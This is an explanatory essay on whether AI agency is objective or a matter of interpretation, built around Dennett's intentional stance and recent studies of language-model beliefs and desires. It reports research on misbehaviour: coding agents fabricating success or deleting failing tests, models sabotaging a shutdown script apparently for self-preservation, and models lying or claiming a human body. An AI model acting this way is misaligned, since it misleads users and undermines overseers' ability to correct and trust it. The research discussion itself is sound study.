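# Whether agency is an objective property of AI systems or a matter of interpretation

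## What it means to ask whether an AI system is really an agent

An agent is a system that acts in pursuit of goals. People are agents on almost any account, and engineers now use the word for software ranging from chess programs to language models that write and run code. Whether such software really is an agent is disputed, as part of a debate about agency that began before the software existed. Realists hold that a system is or is not an agent because of facts about the system itself, such as its causal structure, internal mechanism or history, and that these facts hold whether or not anyone interprets it. Interpretivists hold that what makes a system an agent is that people can predict or explain its behaviour well when they treat it as one.

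### A failed test, described twice

Suppose a programmer has a calendar program that prints the wrong date for some users, and gives it to a coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex CLI, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) calls a software agent. The agent edits the function that formats dates and runs the tests, which fail. It tries another edit to the function, and the tests fail again. It then prints the raw data, which show that the server has the wrong time zone. It drops the original plan and corrects a configuration file, and the tests pass. The programmer, watching the log, remarks that the agent really wanted to finish the job. A colleague replies that it wanted nothing and only computed the next token (a word or piece of a word) several thousand times in a row.

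Part of this argument is about facts that can be checked. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) explains that when a command fails, the error message enters the conversation as more text, and the model often apologizes without trying again. The developers therefore had the surrounding software insert specific advice, such as to read the file again, up to three times per run of errors. So part of the persistence that impressed the programmer may sit outside the model. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) gives the colleague more evidence. Small language models wrote programs for robots, and 252 first attempts failed. With feedback after each failure, the models recovered 85.3% of them within five retries, while drawing fresh programs without feedback recovered 68.3%. Feedback taken from other episodes did about as well as feedback that matched the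 failure, so very little of the recovery in these small models came from diagnosing what had just gone wrong.

The programmer also has evidence. According to *Failure as a Process* (2026), 92% of successful coding-agent runs responded to at least one error signal while recovery was still possible, compared with 37% of failed runs. This is a correlation, but we would expect it if responding to errors helps.

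Both of them could accept every one of these findings and still disagree about the word "only". In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) defines a language model in the strict sense as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each possible next one. Shanahan also regrets that readers took an earlier paper to mean that chatbots are just next-token predictors and therefore cannot have beliefs. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) ask why anyone who reasons this way stops at tokens, since by the same reasoning the model only multiplies arrays of numbers. They imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain why the baseball model is bad at telling you how to whisk an egg. This seems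 a good argument against "only". It does not show that a model "wanted" anything, since the better explanation might mention learned associations between words and never mention a goal.

This question is about more than word choice. *Failure as a Process* also reports that coding agents that cannot recover commonly fabricate a success. Calling that a lie assumes that the system believes it failed. Smolin and Wilder (2026) point out in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that evaluators presume beliefs whenever they define or measure deception.

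### Agents, goals, policies and utilities

Computer scientists' definitions of an agent lean toward treating agency as either an objective property or a matter of interpretation. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) collects seven of them. Russell and Norvig's 1995 definition covers anything that "can be viewed as" perceiving its environment and acting on it, which brings in an observer. Franklin and Graesser's 1997 definition requires action "in pursuit of its own agenda", which sounds like a fact about the system. The definition "a system that acts in pursuit of goals" is meant to be neutral between these views, and the dispute is about what more agency requires.

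A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour works to bring about, and goal-directedness, the degree to which behaviour centres on such an outcome, can be high or low. An intentional state is a state that is about something, such as a belief that the test failed, a desire that it pass or an intention to edit the file. (Philosophers use "intentional" more broadly here than in everyday speech, where it means "on purpose".)

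A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action a system may take, for each input or history of inputs. With h for the history and a for an action, π(a | h) is the probability of a after h. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome or history, with higher numbers for more preferred ones. In one experiment, Smolin and Wilder gave models patients' medical data and asked whether to test for chronic kidney disease. Suppose that a needless test counts as a loss of 1 and a missed case as a loss of 2, and let p be the probability that the patient is ill. Skipping the test then has an expected loss of 2p, and testing has an expected loss of 1 − p. Anyone minimising expected loss will test when 2p > 1 − p, that is, when p is above one third. Here p is the belief, and the two losses, with a minus sign, supply the utility function. The policy specifies only which patients to test,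 so it leaves open whether anything in the system corresponds to p or to the losses.

### From neural network to language-model agent

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. The training program feeds in an example, compares the output with a target, works out which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the error, moves them all slightly that way, and repeats. For a language model, the target is the next token in the text. Pretraining adjusts the parameters Θ to raise the sum of log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ), where uᵢ is the token that actually came next and the others are the k tokens before it. The training text often runs to trillions of tokens. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), developers usually then finetune the model on a smaller set of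 examples, such as instructions with good responses, and after that tune it to people's preferences. They often do this second step by training another model to approximate human judgements and adjusting the language model to score well on them. No programmer writes a belief or a goal into the parameters by hand at any stage.

The result still only returns probabilities. To make a language-model agent, developers wrap it in an ordinary program called a harness. The harness sends the model the task and the record so far, and draws tokens until the output is complete. If the output contains a request to use a tool, such as running a command, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This loop is enough to produce behaviour that nobody programmed separately. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026)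 describes a robot whose model can write a note that a grasp has failed. The robot has no recovery routine, but the note changes the model's next prediction, so the robot reopens its gripper and tries again.

### Four senses of "objective"

People who ask whether a system is *really* an agent are usually asking whether its agency is objective, and they can mean at least four things by that. They may mean that agency is mind-independent, so it would exist even if no mind ever had. They may mean that it is interest-independent, so it does not vary with what the observer cares about. Often they mean that all observers who use the same method get the same answer. Or they may mean that agency is determinate, so there is one right answer to whether a system has it.

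The mass of a stone more or less meets every criterion for an objective property. One laboratory may record it in kilograms and another in pounds, but a fixed conversion relates the two figures, so the laboratories do not disagree.

Velocity is as mind-independent as mass, since two stones could drift apart in a universe with nobody in it. But a passenger on a train and a person on the platform can point identical radar guns at the same suitcase and read zero and 100 kilometres an hour. The question "how fast is it moving?" has no single answer until someone specifies a frame of reference, after which everyone can work out the same figure.

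Being poisonous is a different case. Penicillin would kill certain bacteria even on a planet without minds, but a doctor calls it a medicine because the doctor cares about the patient, not the bacteria. The label therefore depends on the observer's interests. Toxicologists who specify the species and the dose will agree on what happens, but there may still be doses between harmless and deadly at which it is indeterminate whether the substance is poisonous.

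Whether a chess move is good depends on minds, because people invented the game. Given the rules, though, whether a move forces checkmate in three does not depend on anyone's opinion. Every program that searches the position correctly finds the same answer.

So showing that agency is relative to something, or that it has borderline cases, is not enough to show that it is a matter of interpretation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett relies on this distinction in *True Believers* (1981), where he argues that an observer is free to treat a system as having beliefs and desires, or to decline, but that how well the treatment predicts is a perfectly objective matter. That claim concerns the observer's freedom and whether results agree. It leaves open whether the answer is always determinate, and Dennett accepts that in some cases it is not.

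### The range of positions

Strong realism holds that beliefs and goals are particular states inside a system that cause its behaviour. Dennett compares a belief, on this view, to a virus, because outsiders can guess well whether it is present, but the fact is internal. Jerry Fodor, the usual example of a strong realist, took beliefs to be formulae written in the brain in a language of thought. Mild realism, Dennett's own position, holds that beliefs and goals are patterns in behaviour that exist whether or not anyone notices them and need no matching structure inside the system. *Mild realism, causation, and folk psychology* (1995) locates the conflict between the two views in whether beliefs must be inner causes.

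Interpretivism holds that a system has particular beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it has them, and is rational, predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder take this formulation from Goldstein and Lederman. Instrumentalism holds that talk of agency is useful but not true, as when saying that a chess program wants to protect its queen may help you beat it. Eliminativism holds that beliefs and desires don't exist, in people or in machines. Paul Churchland, its best-known defender, expects neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs altogether.

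The labels overlap. Dennett claims to be both a realist and an "interpretationist", and Stich, in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*, recalls that Dennett had also used the word "instrumentalism" but later called that a tactical error. An interpretivist who says that the predictions would work even if nobody ever tried them accepts most of what a mild realist claims. The line between strong and mild realism is sharper. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett imagines two people who attribute somewhat different beliefs to a third person. Both predict well over the long run, but they disagree on a crucial occasion. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact that makes one of them right, while a strong realist thinks there must be.

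Choosing a position does not settle which machines are agents. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports on a May 2026 symposium at which Anandi Hattiangadi denied that language models have beliefs, desires or intentions. This view holds that models lack something agents have, so it is not eliminativism. Dominic Martin set a less demanding standard, requiring representations, motivational states such as goals, and the capacity to act on both. Xabier Barandiaran required that outcomes matter to the system and that it actively maintain itself, and described current AI as intelligence without agency. Jeff Sebo wanted to ask which capacities matter for the moral question at hand instead of whether AI systems are "really" agents.

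### Six test cases

Six systems show where these views differ, though they are not ordered from least to most agentic. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) list seven capacities that make up agency, including representation, planning and learning. They argue that a system can have more of one and less of another, so a single ranking would mislead.

Dennett gives the example of a lectern in a lecture room. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would then predict that it will not move, and we would be right. Every account of agency has to explain what, if anything, is wrong with attributing beliefs and desires to the lectern.

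Unlike the lectern, a thermostat responds to its surroundings, turning the boiler off when the room reaches a set temperature. Dennett observes that the same mechanism, connected to other inputs and outputs, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, which makes it hard to say what its inner state is about.

A chess program examines possible continuations and picks a move. Its opponent can sensibly reason that the program won't take the knight, because it would lose a rook. In a traditional program, programmers wrote the rule for scoring positions, so they can point to a line of code when someone asks where the goal is.

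The gridworld policy has no such line. A gridworld is a small map of squares on which a simulated figure moves up, down, left or right. In reinforcement learning, the training program gives a numerical reward when the figure reaches, say, a marked square, and adjusts a network to make high-reward behaviour more likely. After training, researchers can remove the reward and keep the network, which still maps each position to probabilities for the four moves. The map is small enough to test the network from every starting square.

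For a chat model that answers in text and uses no tools, the first problem is to identify what might be the agent. It could be the trained network, the instance running in one conversation, or the persona that the instance presents. Smolin and Wilder compared instances that shared an initial stretch of reasoning and found that the beliefs one would infer from a model's answers shift as the reasoning continues. This is some reason to distinguish the instance from the network.

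The language-model agent is the system in the programmer's log, which consists of a model, a harness, tools, memory and a task. Its outputs change files, which in turn change its later inputs. In some designs, much of the agent's apparent psychology is stored outside the network. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes language agents that store their beliefs, desires, plans and observations in files, as sentences in ordinary language. Anyone with access to those files can read what the agent is supposed to want and change it.

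## Dennett's three stances and how they apply to trained neural networks

For Dennett, a stance is a way of predicting what a system will do. He describes three, which differ in what the observer needs to know and what they assume.

To use the physical stance, you predict what a system will do from what it is made of, what is acting on it, and the laws of nature. A cook uses this stance to predict what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner.

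To use the design stance, you ignore the materials and assume that the system will do what it was designed to do. Dennett gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can predict from the outside when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The prediction is reliable only if the clock works. If someone pumps it full of liquid helium, knowing its design no longer helps, and you have to use physics to predict what it will do.

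To use the intentional stance, you treat the system as a rational agent and take these steps:

1. Assume that the system is rational.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and purpose. As a rule of thumb, these are all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have. For people, Dennett starts with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain.
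4. Predict that it will act to satisfy those desires in the light of those beliefs.

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) applied all three stances to a chess computer. Someone using the physical stance would trace the electricity from the keystroke to the printed move, which would take impractically long. Someone using the design stance would follow the program's instructions by hand and get the right answer unless the machine broke down. Dennett thought the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to do this. An opponent's best hope was to use the intentional stance and work out which move would be most rational, given the rules, the goal of checkmate and what the computer "knows" about the position. This seldom identifies a single move, but Dennett later estimated that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit.

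The design stance assumes that a system works as designed, and the intentional stance also assumes that the design is good. A chess program with a flaw in its endgame play may run exactly as its programmers wrote it and still make a move that no rational player would. When a prediction from the intentional stance fails, people usually revise the beliefs or desires they attributed to the system before they give up the assumption that it is rational. They can also switch stances. Dennett suggests the intentional stance for the computer's opponent, the design stance for someone redesigning it and the physical stance for someone repairing it, and sees no inconsistency in one person using all three.

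Dennett defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" with the intentional stance, so one lucky guess about a chess move would not be enough. In 1971 he declined to say whether such systems really have beliefs, but by 1981 he held that any system meeting the definition is a believer in the fullest sense.

### What is the design of a trained network?

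Anyone who has a trained network's file can take something very close to the physical stance toward it, because the file contains every weight (parameter) needed to calculate the output. Google's Gemma 3 27B has about 27 billion weights, and producing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each. A person doing one operation a second would need about 1,700 years per token. A computer can do it in a fraction of a second, but it does so by running the model. The calculation gives probabilities for one exact input and must be repeated if a user changes a word.

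(Strictly, Dennett would probably class this arithmetic as a very detailed use of the design stance, since it assumes that the chips work. A true physical prediction would follow the electric charges.)

The design stance is harder to apply because nobody wrote the algorithm that the network learned. It may still be usable, since nobody wrote the design of a kidney either, and Dennett accepts predicting what a kidney does from what its parts do. But an observer has to decide what to treat as the network's design, and there are at least three candidates.

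One is the training objective, such as predicting the next token. From this we can predict that ordinary output will be fluent and plausible, but it is a poor guide to what the network will do outside the training examples. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) discusses experiments in which researchers trained a model to answer simple coding requests with insecure code. In unrelated conversations, the model then expressed a desire to harm people. When researchers changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, training on the same code no longer had this broad effect. The objective in both cases was to reproduce the code, so no one could have predicted from the objective alone which model would express a desire to harm people. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) compare "reduce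 training loss" (the error that training minimises) with an animal's supposed goal of spreading its genes. An animal does not normally think about that goal, and they would not expect a model to think about its loss.

Another candidate is the developers' specification, meaning their account of how the model should behave. Users rely on something like this when they expect a chat model to be polite and accurate, much as they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. Predicting behaviour this way takes almost no effort. But developers have to train a network towards its specification because they cannot build it in directly. When a clock rings at the wrong time, it usually has a faulty part, but a network can depart from its specification even when all its hardware and code work correctly.

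The remaining candidate is the algorithm that interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks, recover. Marks and colleagues describe internal features, or patterns of activity associated with concepts such as sycophancy, secrecy or sarcasm. When researchers add one of these patterns to the network's activity, the assistant behaves accordingly. This seems the best of the three candidates because, unlike the other two, it describes what the network does rather than what people wanted from it. It is also the least complete, since knowing that a sarcasm feature exists does not tell you which future conversations will activate it.

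### One false claim, three predictions

An observer choosing a stance has to consider how accurate its predictions are, how much work they take, how many situations they cover and whether they keep working in new ones. No stance is best on all four for a trained network, as a single output can show. Marks and colleagues mention that a Claude model running a vending-machine business promised a customer a delivery "in person" and said it was wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

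Someone with the weights and the exact conversation could have calculated the probability of every word, including "blazer", more accurately than by any other method. But they could not have used that calculation to predict the model's reply to the next customer.

The developers' specification would have given the wrong prediction, since nobody wants a shop assistant to claim to have a body. The training objective gives a slightly better prediction, because people wrote much of the training text, and people who run shops wear clothes and deliver things. But by that reasoning we should expect chat models to mention their outfits all the time, and they rarely do. Interpretability research might help if it could show that the network was representing a human shopkeeper at that moment.

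The intentional stance also fails on the first attempt. An agent in the model's position ought to believe that it is software and want the customer to get the goods, so it should have arranged some other delivery. The observer can then revise the beliefs and suppose that the agent thinks it is a human employee. This takes no calculation and yields many further predictions, such as that it will suggest a time and place to meet and will describe its face if asked. An observer who uses the attribution only to explain the sentence that prompted it has predicted nothing, but if the further predictions come true, the attribution is justified.

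A belief could be attributed to the network or to a character it simulates. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They consider it risky to attribute beliefs to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with a character in a novel. On this view, the vending-machine model drew on human characters and briefly portrayed the Assistant as human. The researchers are unsure how complete this account is. Anthropic's announcement of the account, which it calls the *persona selection model*, adds that longer and more intensive later training may make models less like characters, which would presumably make predictions based on the character less accurate.

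### Beliefs that change with the prompt

The intentional stance can be very useful with language models. Smith and two colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, give the example of a programmer who decides that Google's Gemini "thinks" a project uses one Python tool when the project uses another. The programmer adds the correct fact to the prompt and tries again. The researchers accept Dennett's practical test for having a belief, but they think attributing beliefs can be much harder with language models than with animals.

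In one experiment, Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a rival model. Gemini then identified itself as Qwen and rarely went back to its own name without long interrogation and convincing evidence. When the prompt instead told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, the sentence "You can stop roleplaying now" was enough to make it identify as Gemini again. The same sentence almost always worked after prompts from MASK, a test of honesty that has models play parts in invented scenarios. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain statement changed what the model believed about itself, while the other prompts started a role-play. They reject the explanation that Gemini was just following its instructions, because the instruction to pretend did not have the same effect. This is suggestive but not decisive, since an instruction to pretend more or less implies that the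 model should stop when told the role-play is over.

Role-play makes a model's beliefs and desires hard to identify, even when nobody mentions pretending. In one MASK scenario, the model guards a secret facility, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely replied that they were, and added stage directions about its rigid posture and calm expression. One observer could say that the model wanted to fool the President, while another could say that it believed it was writing fiction for a user who knew it was fiction. Both attributions predict this reply, so we can't tell from the reply which is right.

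An animal's beliefs are easier to work out than a language model's. Smith and colleagues point out that if you know two out of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, you can often work out the third. We can fairly safely guess that an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, so we can infer its beliefs from its actions. A language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain. A chat model can also act only by producing text, so nobody can catch it doing one thing while saying another. This is easier to check with language-model agents. If a coding agent reports that it ran the tests, we can look in the log to see whether it did.

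### "People are inconsistent too"

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) says that one reason to doubt that language models have beliefs is that they answer inconsistently across users and prompts, and it treats the matter as largely empirical. A common reply is that people are inconsistent too. Dennett accepts that when people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, the intentional stance gives no stable answer about what they believe. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that psychologists and behavioural economists have long documented a gap between people's stated preferences and their behaviour. According to *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), a decision maker can sincerely hold beliefs that break the rules of probability.

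Inconsistency alone does not show that a system lacks beliefs. But someone could use this point to excuse any amount of inconsistency, so we need to know how much of a model's behaviour remains predictable.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that even a perfectly coherent agent will vary its answers if a question is ambiguous or the agent doesn't care about the outcome. They cite a case in which models sabotaged a shutdown script, apparently to preserve themselves. Most of the sabotage disappeared when the prompt made clear that shutting down took priority over finishing the task.

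To rule out these explanations, the researchers wrote 175 clear questions that had either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. They put each question to each model 20 times, and had another language model group the answers that a single agent could sincerely hold together. Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of about 1.06 positions per question, where 1 is perfect consistency and 20 is the worst score. The method counts only glaring contradictions, so the result does not prove that these models are coherent in general.

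Models finetuned on narrow data did much worse. When asked to describe itself, one trained on insecure code gave answers that fell into five incompatible identities. Another was trained on harmless details that together match Hitler's biography, and earlier work had reported that it took on his persona. Graham and colleagues found that it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" as when asked "Who are you?". Someone who predicted its behaviour by assuming it believed it was Hitler would be wrong about how it answers "Who am I?".

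This experiment mostly repeated the same prompt, whereas Smith and colleagues were worried about differences between prompts. Smolin and Wilder tested the effect of different prompts more directly. They used the kidney-disease cases, games of Werewolf (in which players try to identify a hidden enemy), and forecasts of social science experiments. For each of 500 cases in each domain, they asked a model 16 questions, some calling for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They used some of the answers to infer a single number, the model's degree of belief, and used that number to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models scored much lower. They also often required a higher probability before acting if the prompt described the decision as a bet, which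 the strongest models largely did not.

Smolin and Wilder tried two more flexible formulas, one with two hidden numbers instead of one and another with a more flexible relation between belief and choice, but neither detectably improved the predictions. This counts against the suspicion that any sufficiently flexible formula would have done as well, and is good evidence that attributing beliefs is useful in these settings. But the prompts often spelled out the payoffs, so the observer seldom had to work out which desires to attribute to the model, and no prompt tried to give the model a false identity. The study also had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would have been more or less consistent.

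The evidence on desires is more mixed. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) reasoned that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. For example, if it prefers a treatment that eases a disease to some other outcome, it should also prefer a treatment that cures the disease to that outcome. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. GPT-5.4 kept to the right order across all seven versions in 41.3% of the comparisons without reasoning and 58.6% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%. The test is strict, since a single drop in preference as the outcome improves counts as a failure, but the scores are still poor if the aim is to predict a model's behavior from its desires.

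*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports more favourable evidence from 20 models that had to choose tasks and then do them. The models chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetising, than when it was creative, and the preferences of more capable models were more coherent. Perhaps models choose more consistently between tasks they will actually do than between imaginary outcomes. Even so, a preference may not affect how hard a model tries. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) cites research in which models' preferences matched their advice on donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

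### Beliefs and desires against other predictors

A stance can predict behaviour fairly well and still do worse than a simpler method. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared 15 ways of predicting how 12 models would behave in nine evaluations, including tests of lying under pressure, misusing tools and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. They scored each method by the correlation between predicted and measured rates of behaviour, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no correlation.

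| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's description of its own behaviour | 0.04 |
| The model's choice when the question sets its stated values against each other | 0.09 |
| The model's forecast after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same forecast, but about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Another model's forecast, from a record of the target's past behaviour | 0.30 |
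| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The best predictor did not rely on beliefs or desires. Using it was more like expecting a car to skid on ice because other cars have. Asking a model about its values, probably the closest method here to predicting from desires, barely worked.

This counts against trying to learn a model's desires by asking it, but it is not a fair test of the intentional stance. Dennett's observer works out what an agent ought to believe and want from its situation and conduct, and does not have to trust what the agent says. None of the 15 methods did quite that. The average of other models cannot show how one model differs from the rest. In one of two evaluations of whether agents violate a policy, where models differed a lot, its correlation fell to −0.09. No other method did well there either, and the best reached only 0.24.

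## Whether predictive patterns make agency objective

If attributing beliefs and desires to a system predicts its behaviour better than any other method people can manage, that might only be a fact about people. Dennett admits that saying what a thermostat "wants" is a crutch for those who don't understand its mechanism, and that a good engineer can do without it. If a system were a believer only for observers who needed the crutch, the thermostat would be a believer for the householder but not for the engineer. Dennett finds this intolerable, so he insists that observers choose which stance to take but don't decide how well it works.

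Astrology, by contrast, fails to predict people's lives from their birth dates, though people are equally free to use it and many do. Dennett remarks that people have got rich by selling astrological patterns but not by betting on them.

Predictive success alone can't make something an agent, because we can also successfully predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it wants to. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern would do nothing and made up beliefs and desires to fit. The intentional stance has to give us some predictive power that we didn't have before.

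### The Martians and the stockbroker

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that this extra power depends on who is predicting. Martians far more intelligent than us might understand us as completely as engineers understand thermostats. They could track every particle on Wall Street and calculate, days ahead, which ink marks will appear on the tape that reports closing prices, without ever mentioning a belief. It seems to follow that we are believers only for observers as limited as ourselves.

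Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern. Suppose a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, and the Martians predict the exact movements of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. They would not see that the market would have carried on the same way if the broker had dialled and spoken in any of countless other ways, or if a different broker had called. Dennett compares them to someone who doesn't realise that spark plugs of many designs would fit the same engine.

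This does not yet establish anything about beliefs. Many different finger movements will also summon a lift, but that doesn't make the lift an agent, and the design stance is enough for spark plugs. Dennett also needs to claim that people's actions often depend on their beliefs or desires, and on little else that those people have in common.

His next example supports this better. An Earthling overhears Mrs. Gardner on the telephone. The caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and she asks the caller to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. A Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating a vast number of physical events, including the car slowing at a junction five miles away and avoiding a crash. The Earthling's success would look like magic to the Martian. The Earthling's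 prediction works because the caller's plan would survive most changes along the way, such as a red light or a closed shop, whereas the Martian would have to redo the calculation for each.

The Martians could calculate all those alternatives too. If they then noticed that nearly all of them end with wine at Mrs. Gardner's house, they would have found the pattern we describe by saying what the caller intends. Dennett adds that Martians who make predictions and compete with an Earthling must already regard themselves and their opponent as having beliefs.

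### Counting the bits

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett uses six pictures to explain what makes a pattern real. Each has ten rows of ninety dots. A program prints alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, which form five black bars, and changes some dots at random. Sending a picture dot by dot takes one bit per dot, or 900 bits. A sender could instead say "bars, with the following exceptions". Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He takes this criterion from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if nothing much shorter than the series will reproduce it.

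How much the sender saves depends on the noise rate p, the share of dots that break the pattern. An efficient code spends few bits on common events and more on rare ones. Here it spends log₂(1/p) bits on each exception and log₂(1/(1 − p)) on each dot that fits. The average cost per dot is the binary entropy of p:

H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

At 1% noise, encoding the nine exceptions takes about 6.6 bits each and encoding the other 891 dots takes about 0.0145 bits each, for a total of 73 bits.

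| Noise rate | Expected exceptions | Bits to specify them | Bits saved out of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 90 | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 225 | 730 | 170 |
| 33% | 297 | 823 | 77 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 | 0 |

At 50% noise, a dot is as likely to break the pattern as to fit it, so knowing about the bars does not help predict the dots. The instructions for the program that printed this frame still included the bars, but Dennett does not think the picture contains them. Someone who thinks a thing's history makes it what it is could reasonably disagree.

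These figures leave out the bits needed to describe the bars themselves. At 33% noise, that description would have to fit into 77 bits, or fewer than ten characters of ordinary text, so whether the sender saves anything depends on the language they use. The choice of language matters less with more data, because the savings grow with the number of dots and the description of the bars does not. Dennett regards each frame as a window onto a much larger set of data. The choice of language can therefore determine whether a pattern is real in borderline cases, but not when the pattern is strong and there is plenty of data.

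It can also be hard to find the best description. In *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, Gładziejewski (2025) scores models of the string 0110111001101110 by adding each model's length in bits to the number of errors it makes. Repeating "01" eight times has a length of 2 and makes 10 errors, for a total of 12. Repeating "01101111" twice has a length of 8 and makes 2 errors, for a total of 10, the best of the three candidates that Gładziejewski compares. But repeating "01101110" twice reproduces the string exactly, for a total of only 8. That better description was available all along, which is what Dennett means by saying that a pattern doesn't depend on anyone finding it. No general method can calculate the shortest description of a string, so an observer who has found one good pattern usually can't rule out a better one.

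### A chess player made of squares

Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each on or off. A cell's next state depends only on its current state and how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, it is on at the next step. Otherwise it is off.

Five "on" cells in the right arrangement form a glider, which reappears one square away diagonally every four steps. No cell moves, but an observer who thinks of the glider as a moving object can predict where it will be without calculating the state of every cell, provided nothing gets in its way.

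With enough gliders and other shapes, one could build a universal Turing machine, a general-purpose computer, and have it play chess against itself. One estimate for a machine of this kind is about ten trillion cells. At a millimetre per cell, the screen would be three kilometres across. Dennett describes three ways of predicting what the cells will do:

- Apply the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. This never fails.
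- Treat the cells as a computer and follow its symbols. This is much quicker, but goes wrong if stray debris damages the machine.
- Treat them as a chess player that is trying to win, and work out its best move. Someone might do this in their head, but it also goes wrong if the program plays badly.

In the Game of Life, every cell is visible and the rules are fully known, so nobody can suspect that the chess player has some extra ingredient. Yet anyone who refuses to think about chess needs far more computation to predict what it will do. Similarly, the programmer's colleague may have been right that the coding agent "only" computed tokens, but it doesn't follow that the agent's goals are an illusion. It also doesn't follow that they are real in the strong realist's sense, since a strong realist can accept that the pattern exists and deny that it is enough for agency.

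### Jones, Brown and Ella

Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones sees bars with a lot of noise. Brown has found a regularity in what Jones calls noise, and gets only 5% of predictions wrong. Brown says Jones's pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that his simpler pattern is quicker to use, allows more bets, and makes just as much money. Dennett thinks both patterns are real, and that which one to use depends on how serious mistakes are and how much effort the observer can spare.

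That disagreement is fairly harmless because Brown's pattern refines Jones's. A disagreement is more serious when Jones and Brown attribute different beliefs and desires to a person, whom Dennett calls Ella. They usually make the same predictions, but they may disagree about whether she will order steak or lobster, or even whether she will kill herself. Each is sometimes right when the other is wrong, and neither can find anything in the record that would improve their account. This is why Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which account gives Ella's real beliefs.

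The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two ways of reporting the same temperature. Dennett rejects the comparison because the choice of scale never changes the weather forecast, while Jones and Brown predict different things. Examining Ella's brain just before she acts might show whose prediction will be right. But that would mean leaving the intentional stance, and Jones and Brown had already accepted that ignoring such details would sometimes make them wrong.

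Even so, Jones and Brown agree that Ella has beliefs and desires. If both accounts predict her behavior far better than any description that leaves these out, she is an agent on either account. So a system can be an agent even when it is indeterminate what it wants.

Dennett also mentions two people who agree on everything a machine will do but think it is running different programs. They disagree about which of its outputs are errors, and no bet could settle the matter. AI systems can raise a similar question, for example when a coding agent deletes a failing test. It may have been trying to write a correct program and made a mistake, or trying to get a report with no failures and succeeded. Here the two accounts make different predictions, so researchers can look for situations that separate them. They can also restart copies of the model from the same point hundreds of times, which nobody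 can do with a person. We should therefore be able to settle some disputes about AI systems that would stay open if they were about a person.

Dennett claims only that different interpretations of a system can work equally well. For people, he considers radically different interpretations that do so "practically negligible". He expects such ties to become rarer as a system gains more connections to its surroundings. A thermostat's inner state could be about water in a tank just as well as the temperature of a room. If we give the device eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest dealer, it becomes hard to think of another setting where it would work. By this reasoning, a gridworld policy should allow more rival interpretations than a language-model agent with many tools.

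### Too many patterns

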